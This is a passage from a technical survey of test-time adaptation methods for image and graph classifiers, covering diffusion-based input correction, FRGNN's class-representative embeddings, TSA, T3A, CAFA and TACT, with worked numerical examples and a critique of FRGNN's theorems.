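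Finally, the classifier predicts class probabilities for both the original and the rebuilt image, and DDA averages them. If the classifier gives "bus" a probability of 0.4 for the original and 0.9 for the rebuilt image, the average is 0.65.

At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, DDA raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard network, from 18.7% to 29.7%, and that of ConvNeXt-B, a newer and larger network, from 45.6% to 49.4%. Gao and colleagues also tried DDA on the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues had devised to test augmentation. On these, ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points, but two newer networks lost 0.4 and 0.9 points.

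### Small batches and ordered streams

DDA treats every image separately, so its results do not depend on the order or number of images. The next table compares its accuracy on ImageNet-C with Tent's. Swin-T is another newer network.

| Method and test stream | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18.7% | 33.1% | 45.6% |
| DDA, any stream | 29.7% | 40.0% | 49.4% |
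| Tent, shuffled images in batches of 64 | 37.8% | 50.6% | 59.1% |
| Tent, shuffled images one at a time | 11.4% | 25.6% | 45.8% |
| Tent, images sorted by class in batches of 64 | 10.4% | 7.6% | 34.5% |

Updating the weights wins by 8 to 11 points when batches are large and shuffled, but it mostly does worse than no adjustment on single images or sorted streams. This failure matters in practice because a camera that films one animal for an hour produces something much closer to a sorted stream than a shuffled one.

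The version of Tent that Gao and colleagues used may explain part of this. They added a term that rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a sorted batch of 64 contains only two or three classes, and so the extra term pushes the model towards wrong answers. Later methods that update weights are also more stable than Tent. When Zhang and colleagues tested one of them, ETA, it averaged 65.8% and improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions, though they did not sort the images by class.

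DDA does not depend on the stream, but it needs a lot of computation. On a 2018 graphics card, Gao and colleagues measured 13.5 seconds per image for DDA, against 0.7 seconds for MEMO, which updates the weights separately for each image. At 13.5 seconds each, the 50,000 images of a single ImageNet-C corruption take nearly eight days. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds per image but lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

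### When the diffusion model erases the class

*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh et al., 2025) gives an example of DDA making a classifier's error worse. The classifier mistook a fire salamander, in a photograph with artificial frost added, for a black and gold garden spider, but the salamander was still among its five most probable classes. DDA kept the frost, which is part of the image's coarse structure, and made it more prominent. The classifier then predicted "spider web", and the salamander dropped out of the top 25.

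The guidance step causes this because it preserves whatever survives blurring. Blurring removes noise and pixelation, which affect fine detail, but not frost and fog, which cover large areas. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the diffusion model may treat a foggy scene as a natural photograph and so leave it uncorrected. Later tests by Yu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern.

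| Corruption | ResNet-50 before DDA | ResNet-50 after DDA | ViT-B/16 before DDA | ViT-B/16 after DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Snow | 16.8% | 19.4% | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% | 65.7% | 45.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.4% | 31.1% | 55.5% | 56.9% |

Yu and colleagues tested ResNet-50, and Zhang and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the stronger classifier. ViT-B/16 already classifies many of the damaged images correctly, so reconstruction can correct fewer errors and introduce more. With reconstruction, it gained 1.4 points on average but lost more than 20 points in fog.

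Averaging the predictions for the original and rebuilt images limits such losses. With the rebuilt image alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 42.8%, below the 45.6% it achieves with no adjustment, and averaging raised this to 49.4%. But averaging helps only if the original prediction still contains useful information and the wrong prediction is not too confident. Gao and colleagues also warn that a diffusion model trained on biased data may replace sensitive attributes of a person or object with more common ones. Users can at least inspect the rebuilt image, which is easier than inspecting a change to millions of weights.

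### Attempts to correct inputs better or more cheaply

Yu and colleagues tried to preserve each image's class by running four reconstructions in parallel. At intervals, they dropped reconstructions that made the classifier's initial candidate classes less likely and copied those that made them more likely. This raised average accuracy by only 0.5 points over DDA. Even when they guided the process with the true label, which isn't available in deployment, the gain was only 2.4 points. Better guesses about the class would therefore not be enough, and the reconstruction itself needs to improve.

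Other researchers have changed the guidance or the classifier. *GDA* (2024) adds guidance terms that preserve content while changing style, so that it can also handle sketches and other renditions. In *Everything to the Synthetic*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) retune the classifier on synthetic images because rebuilt images still differ from real training images. Retuning requires access to the weights before deployment, which removes part of the appeal of changing only the input.

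*Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) speeds up the correction by training an image editor on pairs of clean and artificially corrupted pictures, but somebody then has to choose the corruptions in advance, as in augmentation. Niu and colleagues describe two methods that need less computation. TF-Cal adjusts the strength of the image's spatial frequencies towards a stored reference from the training data, without generating a new image. Lens changes the camera's settings before it takes the picture.

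Zhang and colleagues propose BETA for models behind a paid interface. The customer runs a small public model on their own computer and learns a faint pattern to add to the images. The small model's gradients are almost unrelated to those of the hidden model, so following them alone does not work. BETA averages the two models' probabilities and adjusts the pattern to make the average more confident. With equal weights, if one model gives "bus" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is only 0.5. The average becomes confident only when the two models agree, which discourages patterns that make the small model confident but not the hidden one.

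BETA raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 62.6%, with one query per image and little delay. Accuracy in fog rose slightly, to 66.1%, rather than collapsing. On a commercial service, BETA gained 5.2 points for $0.40 in fees, while a trial-and-error search cost over $100 for a similar gain. ETA, which updates the weights, still does better on ImageNet-C at 65.8%, but it requires access to them. The July 2026 survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* concludes that no existing method for fully hidden models combines strong adaptation with practical efficiency. The examples it cites date from 2022 and 2023, and BETA's results suggest the gap has since narrowed.

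## How do class-representative embeddings realign the nodes of a graph?

GTRANS searches for a new set of edits for each test graph. FRGNN, the method of Ding and colleagues, avoids this search by computing one feature vector for each class. It assigns that vector to every node known to belong to the class, then runs the trained network again. Message passing carries the change to the nodes whose classes are unknown. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups FRGNN with GTRANS among the methods that change the test data but not the model.

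FRGNN is meant for a common task in which one graph contains both training and test nodes. In Cora, for example, a model learns from a few papers with known topics and then classifies others. The labelled papers stay in the graph at test time, so their features still affect the embeddings of the papers linked to them.

A distribution shift can arise within a single graph because people rarely choose the labelled nodes at random. *Shift-Robust GNNs* (Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of spam detection. Fewer than one account in a hundred may be abusive, so a random sample would include very few abusers, and analysts have to choose which accounts to label in some other way. A model trained on the accounts they choose may learn patterns that don't hold in the rest of the graph.

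### Measuring the misalignment

Ding and colleagues measure the shift by how far test embeddings lie from training embeddings of the same class. Let M_c be the test nodes of class c and N_c the training nodes of that class. Write Φ(X)[i] for the embedding of test node i when the graph has features X, and H[j] for the embedding that training node j had during training. Their measure, the graph embeddings bias, is

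D(X) = Σ_c Σ_{i in M_c} min_{j in N_c} ‖Φ(X)[i] − H[j]‖.

Let D(X) be the sum of the distances from each test node's embedding to the nearest training embedding of the same class, when the graph has node features X. If a class has training embeddings at 1 and 2 and test embeddings at 4 and 5, the distances are 2 and 3, so the class adds 5 to D(X). The aim is to find new features X* for which D(X*) is no larger than D(X).

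Calculating D requires the test labels, so D can help explain the method but can't guide it when it is applied. D also ignores the distance to other classes. Suppose class A has a training node at −1 and a test node at −3, while class B has them at +1 and +3. A boundary at 0 classifies both test nodes correctly, and D is 4. Moving both test nodes to 0 lowers D to 2 but makes them impossible to tell apart. Ding and colleagues do not report D for real graphs. They rely on two-dimensional pictures of Cora's embeddings, in which the test nodes lie closer to the training nodes after the change.

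### From labels back to features

A class-representative embedding for class c is a vector h* that the trained classifier C assigns to c with near certainty. It satisfies ‖C(h*) − y_c‖ ≤ ε for some small ε, where y_c is the one-hot label, with 1 in the position of class c and 0 elsewhere. With three classes, if C outputs the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for a vector, that output is about 0.024 from the one-hot label (1, 0, 0), so the vector qualifies if ε is 0.05.

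To find such vectors, FRGNN learns to run the model backwards:

1. Run the trained graph network on the whole graph and record its class probabilities for every node.
2. Train a small two-layer network to predict each node's features from those probabilities, using squared error as the loss.
3. Feed this small network the one-hot label of each class. Its output, x*, is the representative vector for that class.
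4. Replace the features of every labelled node with the vector for its class.
5. Run the original graph network, unchanged, on the edited graph and read off its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.

On Cora, the small network turns 7 probabilities into 1,433 features, each recording whether a certain word occurs in a paper. Many papers get nearly the same probabilities but contain different words, so a network trained on squared error predicts the average of their features. Each class's representative vector is therefore roughly the average of the feature vectors of the papers that the model confidently assigns to that class. If 40% of those papers contain the word "neural", the vector's entry for that word will be about 0.4.

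This suggests that the replacement could help in two ways. A single labelled paper may have an unusual vocabulary, and an average sends the paper's neighbours a less noisy message. The average may also differ systematically from the labelled papers, particularly if they all come from one part of the graph.

FRGNN doesn't need access to the graph network's internals, so it would work with a model behind an online interface that accepts a whole graph. But it needs labelled nodes in the test graph because without them it has nothing to replace, a limit that Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

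### Testing the theorems

Theorem 1 concerns nodes before any replacement. It assumes that each node's features come from a distribution that depends only on its class, and that the classes of its neighbours are independent draws from another such distribution. Each class c then has an expected embedding e_c, and the theorem limits how often a node's embedding h lies at least a distance t from it:

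P(‖h − e_c‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2l · exp(−t² / (2σ² · l · d · γ²)).

Here l is the number of features, σ is the largest value a feature can take, d is the node's number of neighbours and γ is the largest edge weight.

The idea behind the bound is sound, since an average over more independent neighbours varies less. But the bound is too loose to be useful for Cora, where a node has four neighbours on average. If message passing takes a plain average of a node and its four neighbours, γ is 1/5, and the right-hand side drops below 1 only when t exceeds about 60σ. Two vectors of 1,433 features between 0 and σ are at most 38σ apart, so the bound excludes no possible distance until a node has at least 14 neighbours. A sharper version of the same inequality does little better, since for four neighbours it excludes only distances above 89% of the maximum.

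Theorem 2 states that replacing the labelled nodes' features leaves each class's expected embedding at least as close to its representative vector as before. The theorem depends on Lemma 2, according to which replacing m of n items with a vector y reduces the distance from their mean to y by at least m times the original distance, less a small error. That can't be right, because a distance can't fall by more than its own size. If the remaining items have the same mean as the original n, the distance falls by m/n of its original size.

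Suppose nodes of class A have an average feature of 6 and the representative value is 9. A node that takes the plain average of ten neighbours, all of class A, starts at 6, which is 3 away from the representative value. Replacing two neighbours' features with that value gives (8 × 6 + 2 × 9)/10 = 6.6 and reduces the distance to 2.4. This is a reduction of one fifth, whereas the reduction in the printed lemma is at least 6. After the lemma is corrected, the replacement still moves the node closer to the representative value, but how much closer depends on the share of neighbours with labels.

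When a node has neighbours of other classes, replacement can even move it in the wrong direction. Suppose class B has an average of 4 and a representative value of 1, and a fifth of the nodes in each class have labels. Replacement then moves the average of class A from 6 to 6.6 and that of class B from 4 to 3.4. The table shows the average effect on a node of class A, whose target is 9.

| Neighbours of class A | Average before | Average after | Distance to 9 before | Distance to 9 after |
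|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 5.60 | 5.96 | 3.40 | 3.04 |
| 3 in 10 | 4.60 | 4.36 | 4.40 | 4.64 |

The node with mostly class B neighbours moves away from its target, which contradicts the theorem. The proof shows that each class's average approaches its own representative vector, but then treats the mixture as if every part approached the vector for class A. In this example, the replacement brings a node closer only if more than half of its neighbours share its class.

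The proof also moves between two spaces, because a class-representative embedding is defined as an input to the classifier after message passing, while the algorithm inserts its vectors before message passing. The theory avoids this difference by treating message passing as a weighted sum of features, which doesn't change the number of features. Real graph networks also multiply the features by learned weights in every layer, which can change that number. The networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on Cora, for example, reduce 1,433 features to 32 hidden values.

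Theorem 3 is meant to show that the small network's outputs are class-representative. It assumes that this network reproduces every node's features almost exactly, which is impossible when papers with different words get the same probabilities. Its proof then relies on nearly equal outputs having close inputs, although the lemma it cites shows only that close inputs give close outputs. In the fog example, a classifier may be equally sure that vehicles with window scores of 8 and 20 are buses. A user could check a representative vector directly by giving it to a node without neighbours and seeing whether the model assigns that node to the intended class.

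### Gains on biased samples

The evidence for FRGNN is therefore experimental. Ding and colleagues tested it on three small citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and the larger ogb-arxiv. They created a distribution shift with a sampling program from Zhu and colleagues. The program picks a random node and finds others near it using personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps restarting from the first node. It adds nearby nodes with the same label to the training set, and repeats the process until every class has enough examples. The validation and test sets are the standard ones, so only the training set is biased.

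Each result is an average over 100 runs, from ten biased training sets with ten random initialisations each. A GCN, the standard graph network, scores 80.92% on Cora after training on random nodes but 69.24% after training on biased ones. Zhu and colleagues had measured a similar drop, from 80.8% to 67.6%. FRGNN raises the biased model's score to 74.12%, recovering about 42% of the loss. It recovers 46% on ogb-arxiv, but only 17% on Pubmed and 14% on Citeseer.

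The next table gives the gains in percentage points for four kinds of graph network. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GraphSAGE treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours', and APPNP makes a prediction for each node and then spreads the predictions through the graph.

| Base model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogb-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
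| GAT | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| APPNP | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

All 16 changes are positive, although some are tiny. GraphSAGE gains just 0.5 points on Pubmed, where the standard deviation between runs is about 4 points, and the 100 runs share only ten training sets.

To see which of Cora's nodes FRGNN corrects, Ding and colleagues also grouped the GCN's errors by the proportion of a node's neighbours that share its class. FRGNN reduced errors sharply where that proportion was high but helped little where it was low, so the high-proportion nodes account for most of the improvement. The corrected version of Theorem 2 predicts this pattern.

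### Correcting the shift or spreading the labels?

FRGNN replaces the features of validation nodes as well as training nodes. Validation nodes are labelled examples that researchers hold out, usually to choose settings such as when to stop training. On Cora, including them raises the number of labelled nodes from 140 to 640 of 2,708, or from 5% to 24%. If labelled nodes were placed randomly across the graph, a test node with four neighbours would have a 19% chance of being next to at least one of the original 140, and a 66% chance with all 640. The chance with the 140 is probably lower than 19%, because a biased sample is clustered.

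The 500 extra nodes also come from the standard split, not from the biased sampling program. At test time, FRGNN therefore receives a set of labels that is free of the bias under study and more than three times as large as the model's training set. The unadjusted GCN does not use these labels when it classifies the test nodes.

Known labels alone can be enough to classify nodes accurately in such graphs. In *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, He and colleagues (2020) tested label propagation, an old method that ignores features. It starts from the known labels and repeatedly mixes each node's class scores with those of its neighbours. With 60% of Cora's nodes as training data, it reached 86.5% accuracy, against 85.8% for a GCN. When predicting students' dormitories from a Facebook network at Rice University, it reached 82.2% and the GCN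 only 15.5%. The features there, such as gender and degree subject, are weak predictors of where a student lives, but friends often live in the same building.

A trained model's weights do not hold all the information in the training labels. *Bag of Tricks for Node Classification with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that if a model misclassifies a training node, it has not learned that node's label, which could still help to classify the neighbours. One solution, used in *Masked Label Prediction* (2020), is to supply labels as extra inputs and hide a random part of them during training, so that the network does not learn to copy each node's own label. FRGNN's most useful idea may be to convert each label into features typical of its class, which a frozen model can process without such training.

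Huang and colleagues argue that there is no reason to withhold validation labels at inference if they help. That seems right for practical use, since anyone with 640 labelled papers would want to use them all, but a fair comparison has to give competing methods the same labels. Huang and colleagues reported results with and without the validation labels. On Cora, including them raised the labelled share from 60% to 80% and added about 0.9 points to the group's simplest model. The same number of extra labels is likely to matter more when the share starts at 5%.

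The gains in the table only partly fit this explanation. They are largest on Cora and Citeseer, where 24% and 19% of nodes have labels at test time, and smaller on Pubmed, where only 3% do. But the gain on ogb-arxiv is small, even though 23% of its nodes have labels.

Ding and colleagues report no experiment that separates the effect of correcting the shift from the effect of adding label information, so the contribution of each to the 4.9-point gain on Cora is unknown. One test would be to replace only the 140 training nodes, and another would be to give label propagation the same 640 labels. The most informative test would be to apply FRGNN to the GCN trained on random nodes. That model has little shift to correct, so any large gain would have to come from the labels.

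Both effects weaken when neighbours tend to belong to different classes. *Unifying Label-inputted Graph Neural Networks with Deep Equilibrium Models* (2022) uses an artificial graph in which each node is a date, its label is the day of the week, and linked dates usually have different labels. Huang and colleagues' method, which spreads labels and known errors across the graph, fails there because it assumes neighbours are alike. Networks do better if they learn during training how labels change from one neighbour to the next. FRGNN can't learn such a pattern at test time because its graph network stays fixed.

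### TSA: correcting for changed neighbourhoods

FRGNN changes the features that labelled nodes pass on. TSA, by Hsu and colleagues, instead changes how much each message counts and needs no labels in the test graph.

Hsu and colleagues begin with a limit on how far the error rate can change when a model moves from its training graph to a different test graph:

change in error ≤ B × (2T + N) + F.

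B is the error rate on the worst-classified class in the training graph. T is the total variation distance between the two sets of class proportions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. N measures the change in neighbourhoods. It is the largest relative change in any class's share of a node's neighbours, averaged over the test nodes. F is zero if the features of each class stay the same.

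In the earlier example, the share of same-class neighbours falls from 60% to 30%. If there are two classes and this happens to both, the share of other-class neighbours rises from 40% to 70%. The first share falls by half and the second rises by 75%, so N is 0.75. If B is 20% and nothing else has changed, the error rate can rise by at most 15 percentage points.

TSA multiplies each message by the training share of the neighbour's class divided by that class's test share. If same-class neighbours fall from 60% in training to 30% at test time, TSA doubles the weight of their messages and cuts the weight of other-class messages to about 0.57, which restores the 60:40 balance. FRGNN does not reweight messages this way. It makes some neighbours' messages more typical, but does not otherwise correct a change in the mix of neighbours.

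Even with the right balance, an average over three neighbours is noisier than one over thirty. TSA therefore fits a small function at test time that sets the weight of the neighbours' average relative to the node's own features, depending on the layer and the number of neighbours. Finally, it adjusts the decision boundary with an existing method such as T3A, which compares each node with class averages built from the model's own predictions.

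The table shows the effect of the last step separately from that of the other steps for a GraphSAGE model. The scores are accuracies, except for the particle data, where they are F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of the wanted particles that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

| Shift | No adjustment | T3A alone | TSA with T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graph, strong change in neighbourhoods | 61.1 | 59.8 | 81.1 |
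| Scientific papers, from the US to Germany | 32.2 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| Scientific papers, from China to Japan | 30.1 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| Particle collisions, from 30 to 140 overlapping collisions | 19.4 | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Computer science papers, from before 2011 to 2016–2018 | 51.7 | 48.0 | 49.2 |

Hsu and colleagues built the artificial graph to have the shift that TSA corrects, and on it TSA adds 21 points, while T3A alone slightly lowers accuracy. On papers from other countries, T3A supplies nearly all of the gain. On later papers, T3A lowers accuracy and TSA recovers only part of the loss. Combining TSA with Tent instead of T3A gives 53.6% on these papers, but Tent alone reaches 53.2%. In these citation networks, the choice of boundary method matters more than correcting neighbourhoods.

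Removing parts of TSA leads to the same conclusion. Without the neighbourhood weights, accuracy drops from 65.6% to 45.7% on an artificial graph, but only from 43.5% to 42.1% when a model trained on US papers is applied to French ones. Hsu and colleagues also replaced the record of neighbour proportions from training with the assumption that all classes were equally common. From US to Chinese papers, accuracy was 41.6% with this assumption and 41.7% with the true record, so restoring the original proportions can't explain much of the gain there. Hsu and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit partly to the adjustment for noise.

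TSA is fairly fast. On the largest graph of papers, an adjustment pass takes 1.1 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for GTRANS and 0.5 seconds for ordinary inference. However, TSA has to guess the test labels, and the guesses become unreliable if the features of each class change a lot. It also uses one set of weights for the whole graph, so if neighbourhoods change in different ways in different parts of the graph, weights that help the largest part can harm a smaller one.

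TSA avoids the assumption that linked nodes share a class, which several other methods build into their losses. One of those methods, SOGA, raised accuracy from 19.2% to 29.9% when a model moved from Chinese to Russian papers but lowered it from 31.9% to 21.5% between US and Chinese papers.

### Correcting only the uncertain nodes

Newer work corrects hidden states instead of the input. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTReFT, which keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the embeddings of nodes with uncertain predictions. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.

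For each selected node, TTReFT replaces the hidden state h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are a few directions at right angles to one another. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along them with the new values Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 5), R selects the first coordinate, and Wh + b equals 7, then the result is (7, 5). TTReFT learns R, W and b on the test graph without labels. It hides the features of some nodes and adjusts R, W and b so that a small decoder can reconstruct those features from the hidden states. A second loss term rewards confident predictions.

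On five datasets with an artificial shift in the number of neighbours, TTReFT scored between 1.3 and 5.3 points higher than Tent. On Citeseer, it reached 75.8%, against 70.5% for Tent and 69.4% for GTRANS. On Pubmed, correcting only the most uncertain tenth of the test nodes worked better than correcting all of them, and correcting the training nodes as well worked worst. FRGNN edits only nodes with known labels, but it has a reliable target for each of them, whereas TTReFT has to learn its correction without one.

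Zhang and colleagues also found that adapting with Tent lowered accuracy on the original data by 21% on Citeseer, while adapting with TTReFT did not change it. TTReFT avoids this loss because it keeps the model's weights fixed. Tent users could also avoid it by keeping a copy of the original weights to use on the old data, provided they know which data are old and which are new.

The supporting theorem covers only a simplified network whose test features are a rotated version of the training features. It shows that a correction chosen to counteract the rotation can reduce the error, but not that training without labels will find that correction.

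If a few labels are available in the test graph, *GFMate* (2026) uses them to help fit the decision boundary to the features, rather than moving the features to fit the boundary as FRGNN does. It keeps a large pretrained graph model fixed and uses both labelled and unlabelled data to adjust the class centroids, the points with which the model compares each node. In one test on Cora, a single labelled node per class was enough to bring the centroids closer to the true class centres.

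### Graphs that keep changing

FRGNN and TSA each adapt to one fixed graph, but in a payment network or an online forum new edges appear all the time. Much of the recent work on changing graphs has gone back to updating weights. In *Temporal Memory-Aware Online Test-Time Adaptation on Dynamic Graphs*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) update a model at every step and blend its new weights with the previous ones. The previous weights count for less when a larger proportion of edges has changed. If the graph had 100 edges, loses 20 and gains 40, then 60 of the 140 edges that occur at either time have changed, a proportion of 0.43. The method also averages recent predictions, so that one bad prediction has less influence on the next update.

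*Efficient Memory Crystallization for Graph Learning under Non-Stationary Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise updates parameters over a sequence of graphs while trying to preserve accuracy on the earlier ones. *T3R* (2026) adds learned rotations to several layers, so that training on an auxiliary task at test time conflicts less with the main task. Compared with no adaptation, its best relative improvements are 38% in prediction error on water networks and 50% in a ranking score on a classification task.

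FRGNN could in principle adapt to a changing graph by recomputing its representative vectors at each step, which requires only a small network and no change to the main model. It would still need new labels as the graph grows, because accumulating unlabelled nodes reduce the labelled share m/n around each new node, which weakens the correction.

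## How do class prototypes realign image and text features?

FRGNN computes a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and inserts it into the graph. Most image and text classifiers already contain one such vector per class in their last layer. That layer gives class k the score z · wₖ, where z is the input's feature vector and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. (Many classifiers also add a constant for each class.) Among feature vectors of equal length, the one that points the same way as wₖ scores highest for class k, so wₖ acts as that class's prototype.

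Training places these prototypes where the training features are, so after a shift they can be in the wrong place for the test features. T3A moves the prototypes towards the test features, CAFA moves the test features back towards the training classes, and TACT removes the part of both that the shift disturbs.

### T3A: averaging confident test features

Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, first measured how much retraining only the last layer improves accuracy. They used VLCS, a dataset made from four collections of photographs, and retrained on labelled examples from the collection the model had not seen. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 84.7%, so the features had kept most of the information about the classes.

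T3A tries to move the prototypes without labels:

1. Start a set for each class that contains only its trained weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Run the original classifier on each test input and add the input's features, also scaled to length 1, to the set of the predicted class. This prediction serves as a pseudo-label, a guess that stands in for the missing label.
3. In each set, keep only the M vectors with the most confident predictions, measured by entropy.
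4. Average each set to get the new prototype of its class.
5. Classify the input by its dot products with the new prototypes.

Suppose that M is 2, and that the bus prototype starts at (1, 0) and the lorry prototype at (0, 1). Fog rotates the features, so that a bus now maps to (0.8, 0.6) and a lorry to (−0.6, 0.8). The original classifier still classifies both correctly. The bus prototype becomes the average of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which is (0.9, 0.3), and the lorry prototype becomes (−0.3, 0.9).

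A second bus, in thicker fog, has the features (0.6, 0.8). The original classifier gives it 0.6 for "bus" and 0.8 for "lorry", so T3A adds it to the lorry set. Step 3 then drops it because its prediction is the least confident in that set. The new prototypes give 0.78 for "bus" and 0.54 for "lorry", so the bus is now classified correctly.

But suppose the vehicle already in the lorry set was really a bus in very thick fog, with the features (0.28, 0.96). The classifier is fairly confident that it is a lorry, so its features stay in the set and move the lorry prototype to (0.14, 0.98). The second bus now scores 0.78 as a bus and 0.87 as a lorry, so it is still misclassified.

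T3A limits such damage by taking every pseudo-label from the original classifier, so a bad prototype cannot produce more bad labels. More data will not help, though, if the original classifier keeps confidently mistaking foggy buses for lorries. According to *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023), pseudo-labels are often wrong when the shift is large, which is when correction matters most. *Feature Alignment and Uniformity for Test Time Adaptation* (2023) warns that some mistakes pass an entropy filter, so it adds a second filter for consistency. *FRET* (2025) likewise uses a prediction only if a comparison with the class centres gives the same answer. The bus at (0.28, 0.96) would pass that check too, since it lies closer to the lorry prototype both before and after the adjustment.

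Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on four datasets, each time training on all but one domain and testing on the one left out. With ResNet-50, average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.1%. Ten networks gained between 0.6 and 2.2 points on average. The weakest results came from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different sites, where accuracy rose by only 0.5 points in the main test. On two networks with batch normalisation, accuracy on this dataset fell from 41.7% to 39.5% and from 45.8% to 44.6%.

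Iwasawa and Matsuo chose M using only data from the training domains, so these are fair tests of what a user could expect. The extra computation is negligible, but they warn that a classifier that can change at any time is hard to test thoroughly in advance.

### CAFA: pulling features towards the training classes

T3A changes the decision boundary and leaves the features where they are. Class-aware feature alignment, which Jung, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CAFA*, keeps the last layer fixed and changes the features. Before deployment, it uses the training data to record the mean μ_c of each class's features and their covariance Σ_c, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. About 5% of the training examples are enough for this. The distance from a test input x to class c is then

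D_c(x) = (g(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_c),

where g(x) is the input's feature vector. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to a deviation in directions where the class itself varies a lot. With a single feature, it is the squared difference from the class mean divided by the variance.

For a batch of N test inputs with predicted classes ŷₙ, CAFA minimises

(1/N) Σₙ log [D_ŷₙ(xₙ) / Σ_c D_c(xₙ)].

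The loss falls when an input's distance to its predicted class shrinks relative to the sum of its distances to all the classes. Suppose the window scores of buses have mean 8 and variance 4, and those of lorries have mean 2 and variance 1. A vehicle that scores 6 counts as a bus. Its distance is 1 to the buses and 16 to the lorries, so its loss is log(1/17), or −2.83. At a score of 7, the distances are 0.25 and 25, and the loss falls to −4.62. But a foggy bus that scores 4 counts as a lorry, so CAFA would pull it towards the lorries.

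CAFA aligns features by updating weights. Gradient descent on the loss changes the learned scale and offset in each batch-normalisation layer, and later inputs pass through the changed network. CAFA is therefore a form of test-time adaptation but not of test-time feature adjustment.

The table compares error rates at the highest severity of corruption. Like Tent, EATA updates weights by minimising entropy, but it is more selective about the test inputs it uses.

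| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 82.0% |
| Re-estimating batch statistics | 15.6% | 68.5% |
| Matching the overall mean and covariance | 19.1% | 72.4% |
| Pulling features towards the predicted class only | 13.0% | 59.1% |
| CAFA | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| EATA | 14.7% | 52.0% |

Matching the overall distribution did worse than re-estimating the batch statistics. Jung and colleagues found that this matching brought test features closer to their own class but also closer to the other classes. CAFA prevents this by including the distances to all classes in its loss. But re-estimating batch statistics, which needs no information about classes, achieves about four fifths of CAFA's improvement on CIFAR-10-C and half of it on ImageNet-C.

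On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, CAFA lowered the average error from 53.8% to 48.5%. T3A, which changes only the prototypes, lowered it to 49.9%, about three quarters of CAFA's reduction.

### TACT: removing the directions that vary

T3A and CAFA both rely on the model's own guesses about the test labels. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) propose TACT, which needs no such guesses. They call a feature, such as a vehicle's shape, causal if its relation to the label is the same in training and at test time. A non-causal feature just happened to accompany the label in the training data. For instance, if most of the training photographs of buses were taken in sunshine, a model may learn to treat brightness as a sign of a bus.

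TACT uses data augmentation at test time to find the non-causal part of a feature vector:

1. Make n altered copies of the test input, usually 128 or more, changing only things that should not affect its class.
2. Compute the feature vectors of the original and all the copies.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the m directions e₁, …, eₘ along which these vectors vary most. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
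4. Remove those directions from the input's feature vector z:

   ẑ = z − Σᵢ (z · eᵢ)eᵢ.

5. Remove them from each class prototype in the same way, and average the trimmed prototypes over all the test inputs so far.
6. Choose the class whose averaged prototype has the largest dot product with ẑ.

For example, suppose the first feature measures a vehicle's shape and the second its brightness. The bus prototype is (1, 2) and the lorry prototype is (−1, −2), so the model relies more on brightness than on shape. A bus in the dark has the features (1, −1). It scores −1 as a bus and 1 as a lorry, so the model classifies it as a lorry. Copies with altered brightness differ only in the second feature, so e₁ is (0, 1), and trimming sets the second feature to zero, giving (1, 0). The bus now scores 1 as a bus and −1 as a lorry.

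Trimming the prototypes along the same directions has no effect by itself, because the trimmed features have no component in those directions and their dot product with a prototype is the same whether or not the prototype is trimmed. Liu and colleagues include this equality in their derivations, although they describe trimming both features and prototypes as crucial. The averaging changes the answer, because an averaged prototype has lost part of every direction that TACT often removes for other inputs, including some that its estimate for the current input may have missed.

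In the experiments, trimming only the features raised a score for classifying online comments from 55.4% to 67.8%, and adding the averaged prototypes raised it to 71.8%. On recordings of birdsong, the same two steps raised the score from 22.7% to 25.9% and then to 31.1%. On three image datasets, the averaged prototypes added less than one point.

### When trimming corrects an error and when it causes one

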